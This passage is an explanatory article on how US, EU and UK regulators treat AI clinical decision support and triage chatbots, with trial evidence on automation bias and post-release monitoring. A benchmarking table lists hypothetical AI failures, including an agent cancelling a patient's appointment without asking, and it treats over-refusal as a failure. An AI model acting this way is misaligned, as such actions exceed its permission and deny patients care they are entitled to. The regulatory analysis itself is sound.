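The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the criteria and replaces a version from September 2022. Under the older version, software that gave a clinician one specific recommendation instead of a list of options failed the criterion on recommendations and was therefore a device. Under the new version, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements, a policy known as enforcement discretion. The software is still legally a device, and the FDA could change its policy without a new law.

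The older policy gave developers a reason to add second-best options to keep the exemption, and these could distract a doctor from the right one. But a single confident recommendation probably increases automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without adequate checking. Developers also make the initial decision about whether only one option is appropriate, because exempt software needs no submission to the FDA.

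The FDA still regards software for urgent decisions as a device, because a doctor with minutes to decide on a stroke treatment, for example, has no time to review the basis for a recommendation.

The exemption does not cover software for patients because it applies only to recommendations to professionals. A patient usually lacks the training to judge whether a recommendation has a sound basis, however clearly the software explains it. Under the guidance, the FDA's existing digital health policies still apply to device software for patients and caregivers. Those policies leave some low-risk products unregulated. In 2024, Dexcom added a generative AI feature to its over-the-counter glucose sensors that gives users wellness recommendations. According to MedTech Dive, the company said it needed no premarket submission.

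### Three products and the four criteria

Software must meet all the criteria to be exempt. The table shows how they apply to an image reader that looks for bleeding in head scans, a chatbot that answers clinicians' questions about their patients, and a triage chatbot sold to the public.

| Criterion | Image reader | Clinician's chatbot | Consumer triage chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No analysis of images or signals | Fails | Passes if it takes only text | Passes if it takes only text |
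| Handles medical information | Already a device | Passes | Passes |
| Advises a professional | Already a device | Passes | Fails |
| Professional can review the basis | Already a device | Depends on the design and the urgency | Fails, as no professional is involved |
| Result | Device | Exempt or a device | Device |

Small changes to the clinician's chatbot can change whether it is regulated as a medical device. A chatbot that answers a family doctor's question about a patient's long-standing cough with several options and their sources could well be exempt. If its maker adds a feature that interprets photographs of electrocardiograms, that feature is a device because it analyses a signal. A hospital that buys an exempt tool should therefore ask which functions the vendor plans to add and who will check their legal status.

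The consumer chatbot in the table is a device because its maker sells it for triage. A general-purpose chatbot gives the man with the tight chest the same kind of advice, but its maker can say that it has no medical purpose. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, it stated that the product is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Yet the company also says that physicians helped shape how urgently ChatGPT encourages people to see a clinician, which describes triage. The most important unsettled question about device status is whether such a statement should outweigh what the company trained the product to do. The question is important because so many people already ask general chatbots about their symptoms.

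### Risk classes, evidence and duties after sale in the United States

The FDA puts devices into three classes. Most class I devices, such as bandages, need no review before sale. Class II covers moderate risks and includes most AI image readers. Class III covers the highest risks.

The maker of a class II device usually files a 510(k) submission showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. For software that reads medical images, this often means comparing its results with radiologists' readings on a few hundred past scans. Randomised trials of diagnostic software are therefore uncommon. New kinds of low- or moderate-risk devices can use the De Novo pathway, and later products can claim equivalence to them. Class III devices generally need premarket approval, which requires direct evidence of safety and effectiveness, usually from clinical studies.

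Generative products are only beginning to go through this system. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) cites UpDoc, a language-model product that performs a narrow function under a clinician's supervision, which the FDA cleared through a 510(k) in December 2025. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain such clearances, describes it as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol. That design makes testing much easier, because the protocol limits what the product can decide. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes two less restricted products, Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read, which draft X-ray reports for radiologists to check. This year both received the FDA's Breakthrough designation, which is meant to speed up development and review but does not permit sale.

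After sale, a maker must report deaths and serious injuries that its device may have caused, generally within 30 days of learning of them. It must also run a quality system and submit significant changes for review, except those covered by a predetermined change control plan that the FDA has authorised. The reporting duty works poorly for omissions. If a chatbot tells a man to stretch and he dies at home, his family may never connect the death with the chatbot, in which case the maker will have nothing to report.

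MedTech Dive describes an FDA pilot called TEMPO that exempts participating companies from premarket authorisation while they gather real-world data. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

### The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026

On August 18, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which describes how it might adapt this system and asks 26 questions. The FDA says the paper "does not represent draft or final guidance" and does not settle whether its current legal powers would allow these ideas. Developers should not treat anything in the paper as a requirement or a way to get clearance.

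The paper's framework rates risk on two axes. The first is what a function does: it may give non-directive information, such as a cardiovascular risk score, direct someone's action, act under a clinician's supervision, or act alone. The second is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Innolitics reports several of the paper's examples. Advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, while advice on whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain is high risk, even though the software only provides information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

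The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not make it less directive. A reply such as "It's probably a strain, but keep an eye on it" would presumably count as directing the man to stay at home, which could kill him if it were wrong. The FDA would also assess whole conversations along realistic paths, because a chat that begins with general information can end with instructions.

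According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the framework's chart by design does not determine a product's device status, risk class or binding evidence requirements. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the chart's autonomy axis with the probability of harm and its consequences axis with the severity of harm, the two quantities in ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks. More autonomy makes harm from a wrong output more probable.

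The FDA suggests moving patient-facing functions up the framework's consequence axis because patients cannot check the output. But a patient's inability to check makes an error more likely to cause harm without making the harm more severe. A chatbot whose advice patients act on directly may be closer to an autonomous system than to a tool that informs a doctor. Because the FDA's adjustment is to the consequence axis, a developer who uses only the activity axis to decide how much oversight a product needs could miss this.

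#### Competency-based evaluation

The FDA drew on medical licensing for its two-stage evaluation of generative devices. Licensing boards test doctors' knowledge and reasoning and then observe supervised practice, rather than testing them on every possible patient. Similarly, benchmarking would test a device outside clinical care, and clinical confirmation would then test it under real or realistic conditions. In both stages, the FDA would evaluate the finished product that users see, including its instructions and tools, because a general model's score may not predict how that product behaves.

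Innolitics lists ten elements of benchmarking in four groups. The right-hand column below gives an illustration for each group.

| Group | What the FDA would test | Possible failure with the man with chest tightness |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies, staying within scope, expressing uncertainty | Mentions hospital only in the sixth reply |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge, asking questions, calculation, communication | Never asks whether he is short of breath |
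| Generalisability | Repeated runs, rewordings, different groups of patients | Sends him to hospital for "tight" but not for "kinda tight" |
| Agentic conduct | Planning, noticing faulty tools, pausing before irreversible actions | Cancels his cardiology appointment without asking |

Device makers would specify the test's scope, scoring rubrics, expert adjudicators and acceptance criteria in advance, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). Innolitics adds that rubrics should be based on guidelines or validated by experts, and that adjudicators should be independent of both the device maker and the company that built the underlying model. The independence requirement would also apply to a language model acting as adjudicator. A company that used the same group of physicians for both training and testing would probably not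 meet this requirement.

The FDA lists several methods of clinical confirmation, including evaluation on past patient inputs, shadow deployment, conversations with trained actors, clinicians' adjudication of real cases, and prospective studies. It does not expect every device to need a prospective study. That is reasonable for a tool whose output a radiologist reads before anyone acts on it, but harder to defend for consumer triage, because a prospective study is the only listed method that would show what patients do after reading the advice. In the Oxford experiment, people using chatbots did far worse than simulated patients, and a test with actors would have missed much of that gap.

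The FDA also has to choose a comparator for outputs with no single correct answer. It mentions the consensus of a qualified panel and "a median clinician in practice". The choice could decide whether a product passes. For example, if the panel sends 95% of emergencies to hospital and the median doctor sends 80%, a system that sends 88% fails the panel standard but passes the median-clinician standard. Under either standard, the maker should report how many emergencies the system missed, including those most doctors would also have missed. The FDA acknowledges that some designs may be too small for traditional measures of effectiveness and asks how to set sample sizes.

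#### Escalating too little or too much

One of the safety elements covers recognising emergencies and telling the user to get help. The FDA would look at how long the device takes to escalate as a conversation develops, whether it avoids giving too much reassurance, and how often it escalates too little or too much. A system that sent everyone to the emergency department would do badly, and so would one that refused every question near the edge of its scope, because the FDA also treats over-refusal as a failure.

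This is clearly better than counting only missed emergencies, but a pass mark still depends on how many unnecessary visits are considered as bad as one missed emergency. Makers who propose their own acceptance criteria also propose this ratio, at least implicitly, and a reviewer could ask them to state it. If a maker said it would accept missing one heart attack to avoid 200 unnecessary visits, the reviewer could judge whether that is acceptable instead of trying to interpret two percentages that each look reasonable.

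#### Less evidence before sale and more monitoring afterwards

The most disputed idea in the paper is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards. This monitoring could include repeating the benchmarks periodically, having clinicians review samples of real inputs and outputs, and checking for declining performance.

Rerunning a benchmark can show that an update to the underlying model has made the product worse, but only on the kinds of cases the benchmark includes. If it has no cases of heart attacks that feel like indigestion, running it every night would not reveal that the product misses them.

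In a random sample of 1,000 conversations about chest tightness, about 20 people are having heart attacks. If the product misses 10% of them, clinicians reviewing the sample have two missed cases to find, and they may recognise neither because they don't know what happened to the patients. Monitoring can replace evidence about rare emergencies only if someone follows up the people whom the product reassured.

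Lenz doubts that the FDA will go through with the exchange. Earlier FDA guidance on benefits and risks allowed data collected after sale to fill some gaps in the evidence, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to accept such data.

#### The comments and what has happened since

The comment period on FDA regulation of generative AI in medical technology closed on October 19. *GenAI*, published by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports more than 500 comments with competing advice. Patients, health care providers and device companies submitted comments, Reuter (2026) reported on November 3 in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

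In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, broadly supports the framework, which judges risk by how independently a product operates and the consequences of its errors. The Chamber asks the FDA to refine these two criteria and to exclude software that does not meet the legal definition of a device. It also wants the rules to reflect the experience of providers who have to fit the products into clinical work.

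An Innolitics article had urged companies to support trading premarket evidence for monitoring. Its author had proposed this trade at an FDA meeting in 2024, with nightly checks of a device's outputs to catch any decline in performance. He is a well-informed advocate but not a neutral one, because Innolitics is a consultancy that sells help with the systems device makers would need.

Lawyers disagree about how much the FDA could do under existing law. Lenz thinks the premarket proposals fit existing processes but some of the monitoring might need new powers. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026) argues that the whole approach would almost certainly require new legislation. Mondaq also reports that Rick Abramson, director of the FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence, told the news outlet STAT that the goal is "formal policy guidance", with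 both a broad document and narrower ones. The FDA had only a plan to develop policy when Reuter wrote in November, so the January guidance and the existing device rules continue to apply.

### Device classes in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also defines a device by its maker's intended purpose, but it has no equivalent of the US exemption for recommendations that a clinician can review. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017, under the earlier device rules, that software which checks a patient's data for drug interactions and excessive doses is a device even though a doctor makes the final decision. Software that only stores records or searches the medical literature is generally not a device. A chatbot that answers clinicians' questions about a particular patient could therefore be exempt in the United States but count as a device in the EU.

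Rule 11 of the regulation sets the class of software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment:

| Worst result of a decision based on the software | Class |
|---|---|
| Death or irreversible deterioration | III |
| Serious deterioration or surgery | IIb |
| Anything less serious | IIa |

Read literally, the rule would put almost every triage product in class III, because almost any symptom could occasionally come from a fatal illness. Under guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group, a body of national regulators, the class also depends on how much influence the software has. In a critical situation, software that makes the diagnosis is in class III, software that drives the next decisions is in class IIb, and software that only informs them is in class IIa. Software that reads scans for brain bleeds would be in class IIb or III. A consumer triage product could be in any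 of the three classes, but it is hard to argue that its advice only informs a decision when the patient has nothing else to go on.

Every device in these classes needs approval from a notified body, an organisation that national authorities designate to assess devices. The maker must provide a clinical evaluation, which can use existing literature, studies of equivalent products and new studies. After sale, the maker must collect performance data and periodically update its safety report. It must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died.

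### The EU's AI Act

The EU AI Act adds further duties for high-risk systems. AI in a medical device is high-risk if a notified body must assess the device, and Rule 11 puts nearly all diagnostic AI in classes that need this assessment. The Act's separate list of high-risk uses includes emergency healthcare patient triage.

These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, reports that an amending law took effect on July 27 and postponed them. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 for the separately listed uses, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A product for emergency triage may fall into both categories, so its maker should plan for the earlier date unless regulators confirm that the later one applies.

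Four of the duties bear directly on systems that developers train with clinicians' judgments.

The EU AI Act's risk management rule requires the maker to identify foreseeable risks to health, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them throughout the product's life. The maker must test the product against metrics and thresholds that it has set in advance. The Act does not specify the thresholds, so a maker could satisfy this rule with a poor ratio of missed emergencies to unnecessary visits if it had recorded that ratio as its threshold before testing.

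Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The maker must examine where the data came from, how people annotated and labelled them, what assumptions those people made and what is missing. If a clinic records two undetected heart attacks as muscle strains, inspecting the charts cannot reveal the error. Because the data need only be free of errors "as far as possible", it is debatable whether the maker should have paid for follow-up.

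The EU AI Act's human oversight rules require that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The maker must also help them remain aware of automation bias. These rules suit a hospital product well, but the only person present during a conversation with a consumer chatbot may be the patient, who cannot exercise medical oversight of the advice.

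**Feedback loops.** If a system keeps learning after its release, the maker must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Suppose a triage model rates patients with indigestion-like symptoms as low priority, doctors follow its advice and send them home, and the maker then trains the model on their decisions. The new labels would appear to confirm the original mistake. Because the rule is worded to cover systems that learn in use, a maker who freezes each version and retrains the next one in-house might argue that it does not apply, but the same labels would still have to satisfy the rule on data quality.

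#### A proposal to change how the Act applies to devices

In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a broader reform of the device rules. The reform would move medical devices to a different part of the AI Act's list of regulated products, so the Act's high-risk duties would no longer apply directly to AI in devices. The Commission could instead introduce corresponding requirements through the device rules. The proposal would also revise Rule 11 so that more software could qualify for a lower risk class.

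Under the proposal, manufacturers would follow one set of rules and probably undergo one assessment. The effect on patients would depend on whether, and how soon, the Commission added equally demanding requirements on data, oversight and feedback loops to the medical device rules. Some products could also avoid review by a notified body if they were placed in a lower risk class. The proposal becomes law only if the European Parliament and the member states adopt it, and they can amend it first. Even then, emergency triage might remain high-risk because it is on the AI Act's separate list of uses.

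### The United Kingdom

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK. Great Britain's rules derive from EU directives that the EU has since replaced with the Medical Device Regulation, which Northern Ireland follows. In Great Britain, much diagnostic and triage software falls in class I, and its maker can declare compliance without an outside assessment. The MHRA has said it intends to move more of this software into higher classes.

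In its 2023 statement *Large Language Models and software as a medical device*, the MHRA said that a general model is unlikely to be a medical device if its maker does not claim a medical purpose for it, but that a model a company develops or adapts for a medical purpose is likely to be one. This is close to the American and European approaches and leaves the same gap for general chatbots that people use for triage.

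Since June 2025, device makers in Great Britain have had stricter duties after their products go on sale. They must actively collect safety data on their devices and report serious incidents sooner than before, generally within 15 days. The MHRA also runs AI Airlock, a programme in which makers test products under its supervision and both sides learn what evidence is useful. In September 2025, the agency set up a national commission to advise it on new rules for AI in healthcare. The UK has no counterpart to the EU's AI Act, so it regulates these systems mainly through its medical device rules.

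The next table shows the likely regulatory status of the same products in each jurisdiction. The exact class depends on the manufacturer's claims and the product's design.

| Product | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader for brain bleeds | Usually class II, FDA review | Class IIb or III, notified body | Class I or IIa |
| Chatbot for clinicians | Exempt if it meets all four criteria | Class IIa or higher if it advises on individual patients | Device, often class I |
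| Chatbot sold for public triage | Device, class depends on its function | Class IIa, IIb or III | Device, often class I |
| General chatbot without a medical purpose | Not a device | Not a device | Not a device |

The last row covers the products that most people use. A company that builds and tests a triage chatbot and labels it as one faces more legal duties than a company whose general chatbot answers the same message with a warning underneath. This gives companies a strange incentive to avoid the label, and stricter rules for labelled products alone would strengthen it.

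### The argument for lighter rules

Innolitics makes the most detailed case for requiring less evidence before sale. A premarket study tests one version of a model on one population, months before launch. Its cost comes before the product has earned anything and can bankrupt a small company. Monitoring can detect failures that nobody predicted, and it continues to work when the model or its users change. On this view, requiring less testing before sale and more monitoring afterward saves companies money and gives the FDA more evidence.

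The Chamber of Commerce emphasises the harm of delay and argues that badly calibrated rules, whether too strict or too loose, could keep useful tools from patients, discourage investment or let foreign competitors take the lead. AdvaMed, which represents device companies, has argued that the FDA's existing powers are sufficient for generative AI (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*). MedTech Dive reported that device companies also opposed universal monitoring requirements in comments on an earlier FDA request about performance in use. They preferred a risk-based approach that uses manufacturers' existing quality measures.

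These arguments are strongest for products that doctors check and that make frequent, visible errors. A radiologist who corrects an AI's draft reports every day will soon notice if the drafts get worse, and the corrections give the maker plenty of data.

Monitoring after release is weaker for rare emergencies. Suppose a triage product misses 5% of heart attacks. Monitors would have to follow 59 patients with heart attacks, or about 2,950 people with chest tightness, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one miss. By then, the product would on average have missed about three. A test on past records could find the same weakness without endangering anyone, if the records included the kinds of heart attack the product misses.

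### The argument for stricter rules

Calls for stricter rules often focus on what happens after a device is sold. MedTech Dive reports that patients who answered the FDA's earlier request called for stronger reporting. Medical groups agreed that monitoring matters but said that manufacturers should be responsible for it. According to 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA Adopt Risk-Based Oversight AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the American Hospital Association told the FDA that monitoring still has gaps and that some risks may emerge only after deployment. The association wanted the amount of monitoring to depend on each product's risk.

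The American College of Radiology told the FDA that the routes to market need updating for generative products, according to Al-Faruque, whereas AdvaMed considers the existing system sufficient. Software that detects one kind of bleed can be compared with earlier software that does the same. But a product that writes a whole X-ray report can make errors about any organ in the image, and there may be no similar product to compare it with.

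Strict rules also have drawbacks. A small company may be unable to pay for a large prospective study, and patients may turn to a general chatbot that no regulator has reviewed. The best compromise is to relax premarket evidence requirements only where monitoring after release could find the errors that matter. For a tool that drafts reports, that may mean reviewing a sample of the radiologists' corrections. For consumer triage, it would mean linking advice to what later happened to the patient, and testing the tool on past records of rare emergencies before release. Regulators should not relax the requirements for a company that cannot follow up its users.

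### Whether any regulator asks how human feedback was gathered

None of these regimes specifically requires makers to explain how clinicians' comparisons, rubrics or edits shaped a model. The EU's AI Act comes closest, because its rules on technical documentation call for the origin of the training data, the labelling procedures and what the system is designed to optimise. Preference data are training data, so a reasonable assessor could ask who the raters were, what instructions they received and how the maker turned their choices into a reward. But the Act was not written with reward models in mind, and it does not require figures for agreement between raters or the ratio of under-triage to over-triage.

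A company that builds a device on another firm's general-purpose model may not know who supplied the human feedback used to train it. The AI Act requires makers of these models to document how they trained them and what they optimised them for. They must give regulators the full documentation on request, but companies that build on the model get a shorter version. A device maker could therefore learn that its supplier used human feedback, but not whether the feedback came from cardiologists or members of the public.

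The FDA pays more attention to judgments used as a reference standard. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, it recommends that makers describe how they established the standard, including the clinicians' role. This covers the radiologists who label test scans and, where the same methods are used, those who label training scans. The draft does not include a recommendation to describe how raters' preferences became a chatbot's reward.

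The August discussion paper would allow the developer of a general model to file confidential information with the FDA, and device makers to cite it with permission. According to Innolitics, the file could cover the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures in healthcare, results for different groups and promises to announce updates. Filing would be voluntary, and the FDA notes that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". The list does not mention raters or rewards, and British device rules do not address them either.

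A reasonable argument for leaving human feedback out of the requirements is that regulators care whether the finished product harms patients, and a good test should detect bad advice whatever caused it. Medical licensing boards similarly do not inspect every textbook a doctor has read.

If the same physicians influenced both the training and the test, the product can pass by repeating their mistakes. The FDA's proposed rule that adjudicators must be independent would prevent this, but a reviewer can enforce it only by comparing the adjudicators with a list of the people who supplied the feedback. Makers should keep this list, along with the raters' specialties, instructions and levels of agreement, even where the law doesn't require it.

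## Clinician review, monitoring and retraining after release

Many of the rules above rely on a clinician to catch a system's mistakes. The US exemption for decision support assumes that a doctor can review the basis for each recommendation, and the EU's AI Act requires makers to support human oversight. But in experiments, doctors often fail to notice when a system's advice is wrong.

### Doctors who get wrong advice

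*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of 44 doctors working in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

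*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and doctors given flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. These scores are averages over six cases, so if the whole difference came from the three cases with planted errors, doctors given flawed advice scored about 28 points lower on those three.

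Every doctor in this trial had AI advice, so the trial cannot show whether wrong advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a simulated study of 223 health professionals, suggests that it is, because wrong AI advice made them less accurate than they were unaided.

Experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A real product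 would probably make fewer errors, which could either reduce the harm to radiologists' accuracy or make them less alert to the errors that remain.

Showing the reasons for an AI's advice does not reliably prevent false reliance on it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 physicians, who answered dermatology questions and could then revise their answers after seeing an AI's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 right ones.

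In 48 cases, the physician was initially right and the AI was wrong. Physicians abandoned their correct answer in 17 of these cases, or about 35%. They did so in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a source supported the AI's answer, but in only 2 of the 25 where they thought none did. The researchers did not assign the citations at random, so the more persuasive wrong answers may have come with the more convincing sources. Even so, a regulator should not assume that doctors will catch an AI's error because they can read its sources.

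### Doctors who get good advice

The later version of the NOHARM paper includes a randomised trial of whether doctors use correct advice. Wu and colleagues recruited 101 US generalist physicians, mostly in internal, family and emergency medicine. Each wrote management plans for six of the benchmark's cases, two under each of three conditions: conventional resources without AI, a chat window with GPT-5.4, and any resource they liked. The order varied between physicians. The researchers scored the 606 plans by the same method they used for the models.

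Physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than in the one that did not. But they still scored lower than many AI systems alone, and they often left out appropriate recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. When they used the chat window, they sent an average of only 1.8 messages per case. If they had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either their own plans or the recommendations it had given them.

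The trial probably overstates the loss somewhat, because a physician may take a routine step without writing it in the plan. It also measured the quality of whole plans rather than how often physicians spotted wrong advice. But omissions account for most of the severe errors in NOHARM, and this trial shows that physicians often leave a needed action out of their plans even when it is on their screens.

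### An AI check in Kenyan clinics

The best evidence from real care comes from Penda Health, a Kenyan clinic chain. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and an internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, reads their notes during the visit and flags possible mistakes in green, yellow or red. It uses GPT-4o with Penda's own instructions.

Penda randomly gave half its clinicians the tool, and *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) studied nearly 40,000 visits in 15 clinics. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated the notes from 5,666 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, selected the raters and helped write the paper.

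Raters who read notes can mistake better writing for better care, especially when the tool prompts clinicians to write more. Penda also called patients after eight days. In the AI group, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A later trial mainly measured patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, and being harmed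 by a missed diagnosis.

Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, so the result makes a benefit that large unlikely but leaves a smaller one possible. Expert reviewers again rated the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans better.

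Some benefits would not show up in such a trial. One clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch an infant's heart defect she would otherwise have missed, and a specialist confirmed the defect. A few such cases, however important to the children, barely change a two-week failure rate. Rare harms could go unnoticed for the same reason, so the trial's finding of no serious events related to the tool does not prove that the tool causes none.

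### Advice before or after the doctor's own judgment

A system can show its advice before the doctor forms an opinion or after she records one. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial of both orders by Everett and colleagues. Doctors did better with the AI than with conventional resources in either order. This result supports either order for overall accuracy, but it does not show which order helps doctors catch wrong advice.

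There are two good reasons to withhold the AI's answer until the doctor has recorded her own. If she has already committed to "possible heart attack", she has a view that the AI's reassurance can conflict with, though she may still give it up, as some physicians in the dermatology study did. Her first answer also shows the developer what she thought without the AI, which is valuable for retraining.

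Advice can also come too late. Penda first considered running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan, and changing it in front of the patient was uncomfortable. The check now runs each time the clinician finishes a section of the notes. It answers in under three seconds on average, because slower versions had responded after clinicians in busy clinics had already decided. When minutes matter, as with a suspected stroke, the system should warn the clinician immediately.

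### When to interrupt

The first version of Penda's system gave feedback only when a clinician asked for it, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. The second version checks every visit but interrupts only for red alerts, which the clinician has to acknowledge. Yellow alerts appear as a bell that the clinician can ignore.

Penda had difficulty setting the threshold for red alerts. In early tests, the tool raised one whenever the notes lacked parts of the patient's history. These alerts were reasonable, but clinicians could not have acted on all of them, and Penda found that clinicians may start to ignore alerts when there are too many. It therefore relaxed the rule for missing history but kept red alerts for missing vital signs.

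Clinicians do not always act on an alert, even when the interruption is well chosen. Penda tracks the share of visits in which the last check is still red. A high share can mean that clinicians did not see the alerts, did not read them, or chose not to act on them. In the first study, this share was initially 35% to 40% in both groups. For clinicians without the tool, the software ran in the background and recorded the alerts it would have shown. The share fell to 20% in the AI group only after Penda made the tool more reliable, coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with their colleagues.

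The later trial added no such incentives. Experts reviewed 1,000 of its red alerts and judged 91.8% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed only 19.5%.

Penda added the green tick because clinicians were waiting to see whether an alert would appear, but some may read it as approval. In the first study, physicians found treatment errors in 33.6% of visits that ended green, compared with 68.1% of those that ended with a red treatment alert. The physicians agreed only weakly about what counted as an error, so the exact figures are uncertain. A designer could replace the tick with wording such as "check complete", which makes no claim about the treatment.

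### Which outcomes to follow up

Reviewers miss some errors, so someone has to check what happened to the patients. The next table shows a possible schedule for a clinic that uses a triage system for chest tightness.

| When | What to find out | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | Number of alarms and overrides, system failures, staff safety reports | The clinic's safety lead |
| Day 3 | Whether the patient got worse or sought care elsewhere | A caller who does not know what the system advised |
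| Day 14 | The same, plus any new diagnosis | The same caller |
| Day 30, then every few months | Hospital admissions, later diagnoses and deaths | An analyst who links the clinic's records to others |
| After each serious event | Whether the patient already had an emergency when he made contact | Two doctors who have not seen the system's output |

The calls on days 3 and 14 and the paired reviewers come from the trial by Agweyu and colleagues, which used a third doctor to settle disagreements. Hiding the system's output from the reviewers matters because automation bias can affect them as much as the treating doctor. The right follow-up intervals depend on the illness, since a missed heart attack usually becomes apparent within days, while a missed cancer may take a year.

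The reliability of telephone follow-up depends on how many patients answer. The trial's callers kept trying for weeks and lost contact with fewer than 1% of patients, but in Penda's routine follow-up only about 39% answered. Those who do not answer may include the worst cases, such as patients who died at home, so the clinic also needs the linked records.

As with the clinicians' own diagnoses, the follow-up has to include people whom the system reassured, or the miss rate will look like zero.

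### How long it takes to notice a change

Suppose a system missed 5% of emergencies when the clinic adopted it, and the rate has since doubled to 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this with a one-sided test at the 5% level, the clinic needs about

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

verified emergencies, where p₀ is the old miss rate and p₁ the new one. The number 1.645 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With p₀ = 0.05 and p₁ = 0.10, n is about 150.

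If 2% of people with chest tightness have a heart attack, a clinic must follow up about 7,500 people to find 150 heart attacks. A clinic that hears from 50 such people a week would need almost three years. Twenty such clinics that pooled their data would need less than eight weeks. But pooling does not reduce the harm before detection, because the system would still miss about 15 heart attacks instead of the expected seven or eight.

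The formula is approximate because misses come in whole numbers. With 150 emergencies, the clinic would raise an alarm at 13 misses. An unchanged system would reach that number about 4% of the time, and a system with a 10% miss rate about 75% of the time. Lowering the alarm threshold to 12 raises these figures to about 7% and 83%.

Frequent checks also make false alarms more likely. If the clinic tests each month's new cases separately at the 5% level, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm a year (1 − 0.95¹²), even if nothing has changed. It should decide in advance how often to check and use a stricter threshold for each check.

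Alarm counts are available sooner but reveal little about misses. In 1,000 people with chest tightness, about 20 have a heart attack, so if the miss rate rises from 5% to 10%, the system misses one more heart attack and raises one fewer alarm. The example system raises about 116 alarms per 1,000 people, and nobody would notice a fall to 115. The count is still worth watching because a sudden drop to 50 would reveal a broken data feed or a changed model within days.

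Because the most important measure is slow, the clinic should also investigate each missed emergency. One case can reveal a fault, such as a model that treats any mention of indigestion as reassuring, long before the statistics do. Penda lets any staff member file a safety report. Its quality team then checks whether the AI caused the harm, failed to prevent it, or gave a warning that nobody acted on.

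### Retraining on what reviewers accept

Each time a doctor accepts or overrides a recommendation from a system in use, the developer gets another label of human feedback. But the doctor made that decision after seeing the recommendation, so the label partly reflects the system's output.

Suppose the model misses 10 of 100 emergencies, and reviewers accept 40% of those misses and correct the rest. For simplicity, assume they never overturn a correct alarm.

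| Emergencies | Model's advice | Reviewer's final decision | Label for retraining |
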